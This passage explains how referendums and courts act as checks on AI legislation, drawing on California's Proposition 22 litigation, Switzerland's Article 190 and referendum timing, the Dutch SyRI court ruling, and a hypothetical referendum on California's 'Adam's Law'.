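A dispute may continue in court after a vote. Opponents challenged Proposition 22 after voters accepted it in 2020, and California's Supreme Court upheld it only in July 2024. American judges can also strike down a law on free-speech grounds. In 2023 a federal judge blocked a Californian law on the design of online services for children, partly because it would have affected what companies could publish. A company that lost a vote on chatbots could make a similar argument about what its software writes.

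Article 190 requires Swiss judges to apply federal laws, so a company that lost a referendum could not ask them to strike down the AI act as unconstitutional. This makes the popular vote more final, but it also leaves minorities less protected if a majority accepts an AI law that harms them, such as one that lets the police scan only certain neighbourhoods. In a country where courts can strike down national laws, people could challenge that law without collecting signatures.

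The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data and flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil society groups and individual citizens sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state stopped using the system without any public vote. The judges were able to examine how SyRI worked and whether it had enough safeguards, while voters in a referendum could only have accepted or rejected the legislation.

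The Swiss Federal Council includes the largest parties and stays in office after losing a referendum, so voters can reject its AI act without bringing down the government. Where one party or a narrow coalition governs, the opposition has more to gain from turning a referendum into a vote on the government, which would change why people vote no. Suppose 60 of 100 voters like an AI act, but 15 of those 60 vote no because they dislike the prime minister. The act would get 45% and fail, unless enough government supporters who dislike the act voted yes out of loyalty. Lawmakers would learn little from the result about which AI rules the public wants.

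A single majority also has less practice negotiating with its opponents before a vote. It might respond to the threat of a referendum by improving the bill, as Swiss governments often do, or by weakening the referendum. The Dutch coalition had only 76 of the 150 seats in the lower house when it took office, but that was enough to abolish the referendum. A country that wanted a lasting check on AI law would have to put the referendum in its constitution.

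The Swiss vote on federal questions up to four times a year, so a challenged law usually reaches them within about a year. California holds votes on initiatives and referendums only at November elections in even years. If opponents had collected enough signatures against Adam's Law after Newsom signed it in September 2026, Californians would have voted on it in November 2028. The law could have stayed suspended for over two years while companies released several generations of chatbots.

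More voting days would shorten that delay, but each one costs money and requires voters' attention. In November 2020, Californians decided on 12 statewide measures on the same day that they voted for president and other offices. On a ballot like that, voters would have to divide their attention between a technical AI law and everything else, and those who could not judge the law might skip the question or vote no. But when votes are rare, parties have little chance to learn how to respond to a defeat, and voters have little chance to learn whether parliament will listen. This happened in the Netherlands, which held only two referendums under its 2015 law.
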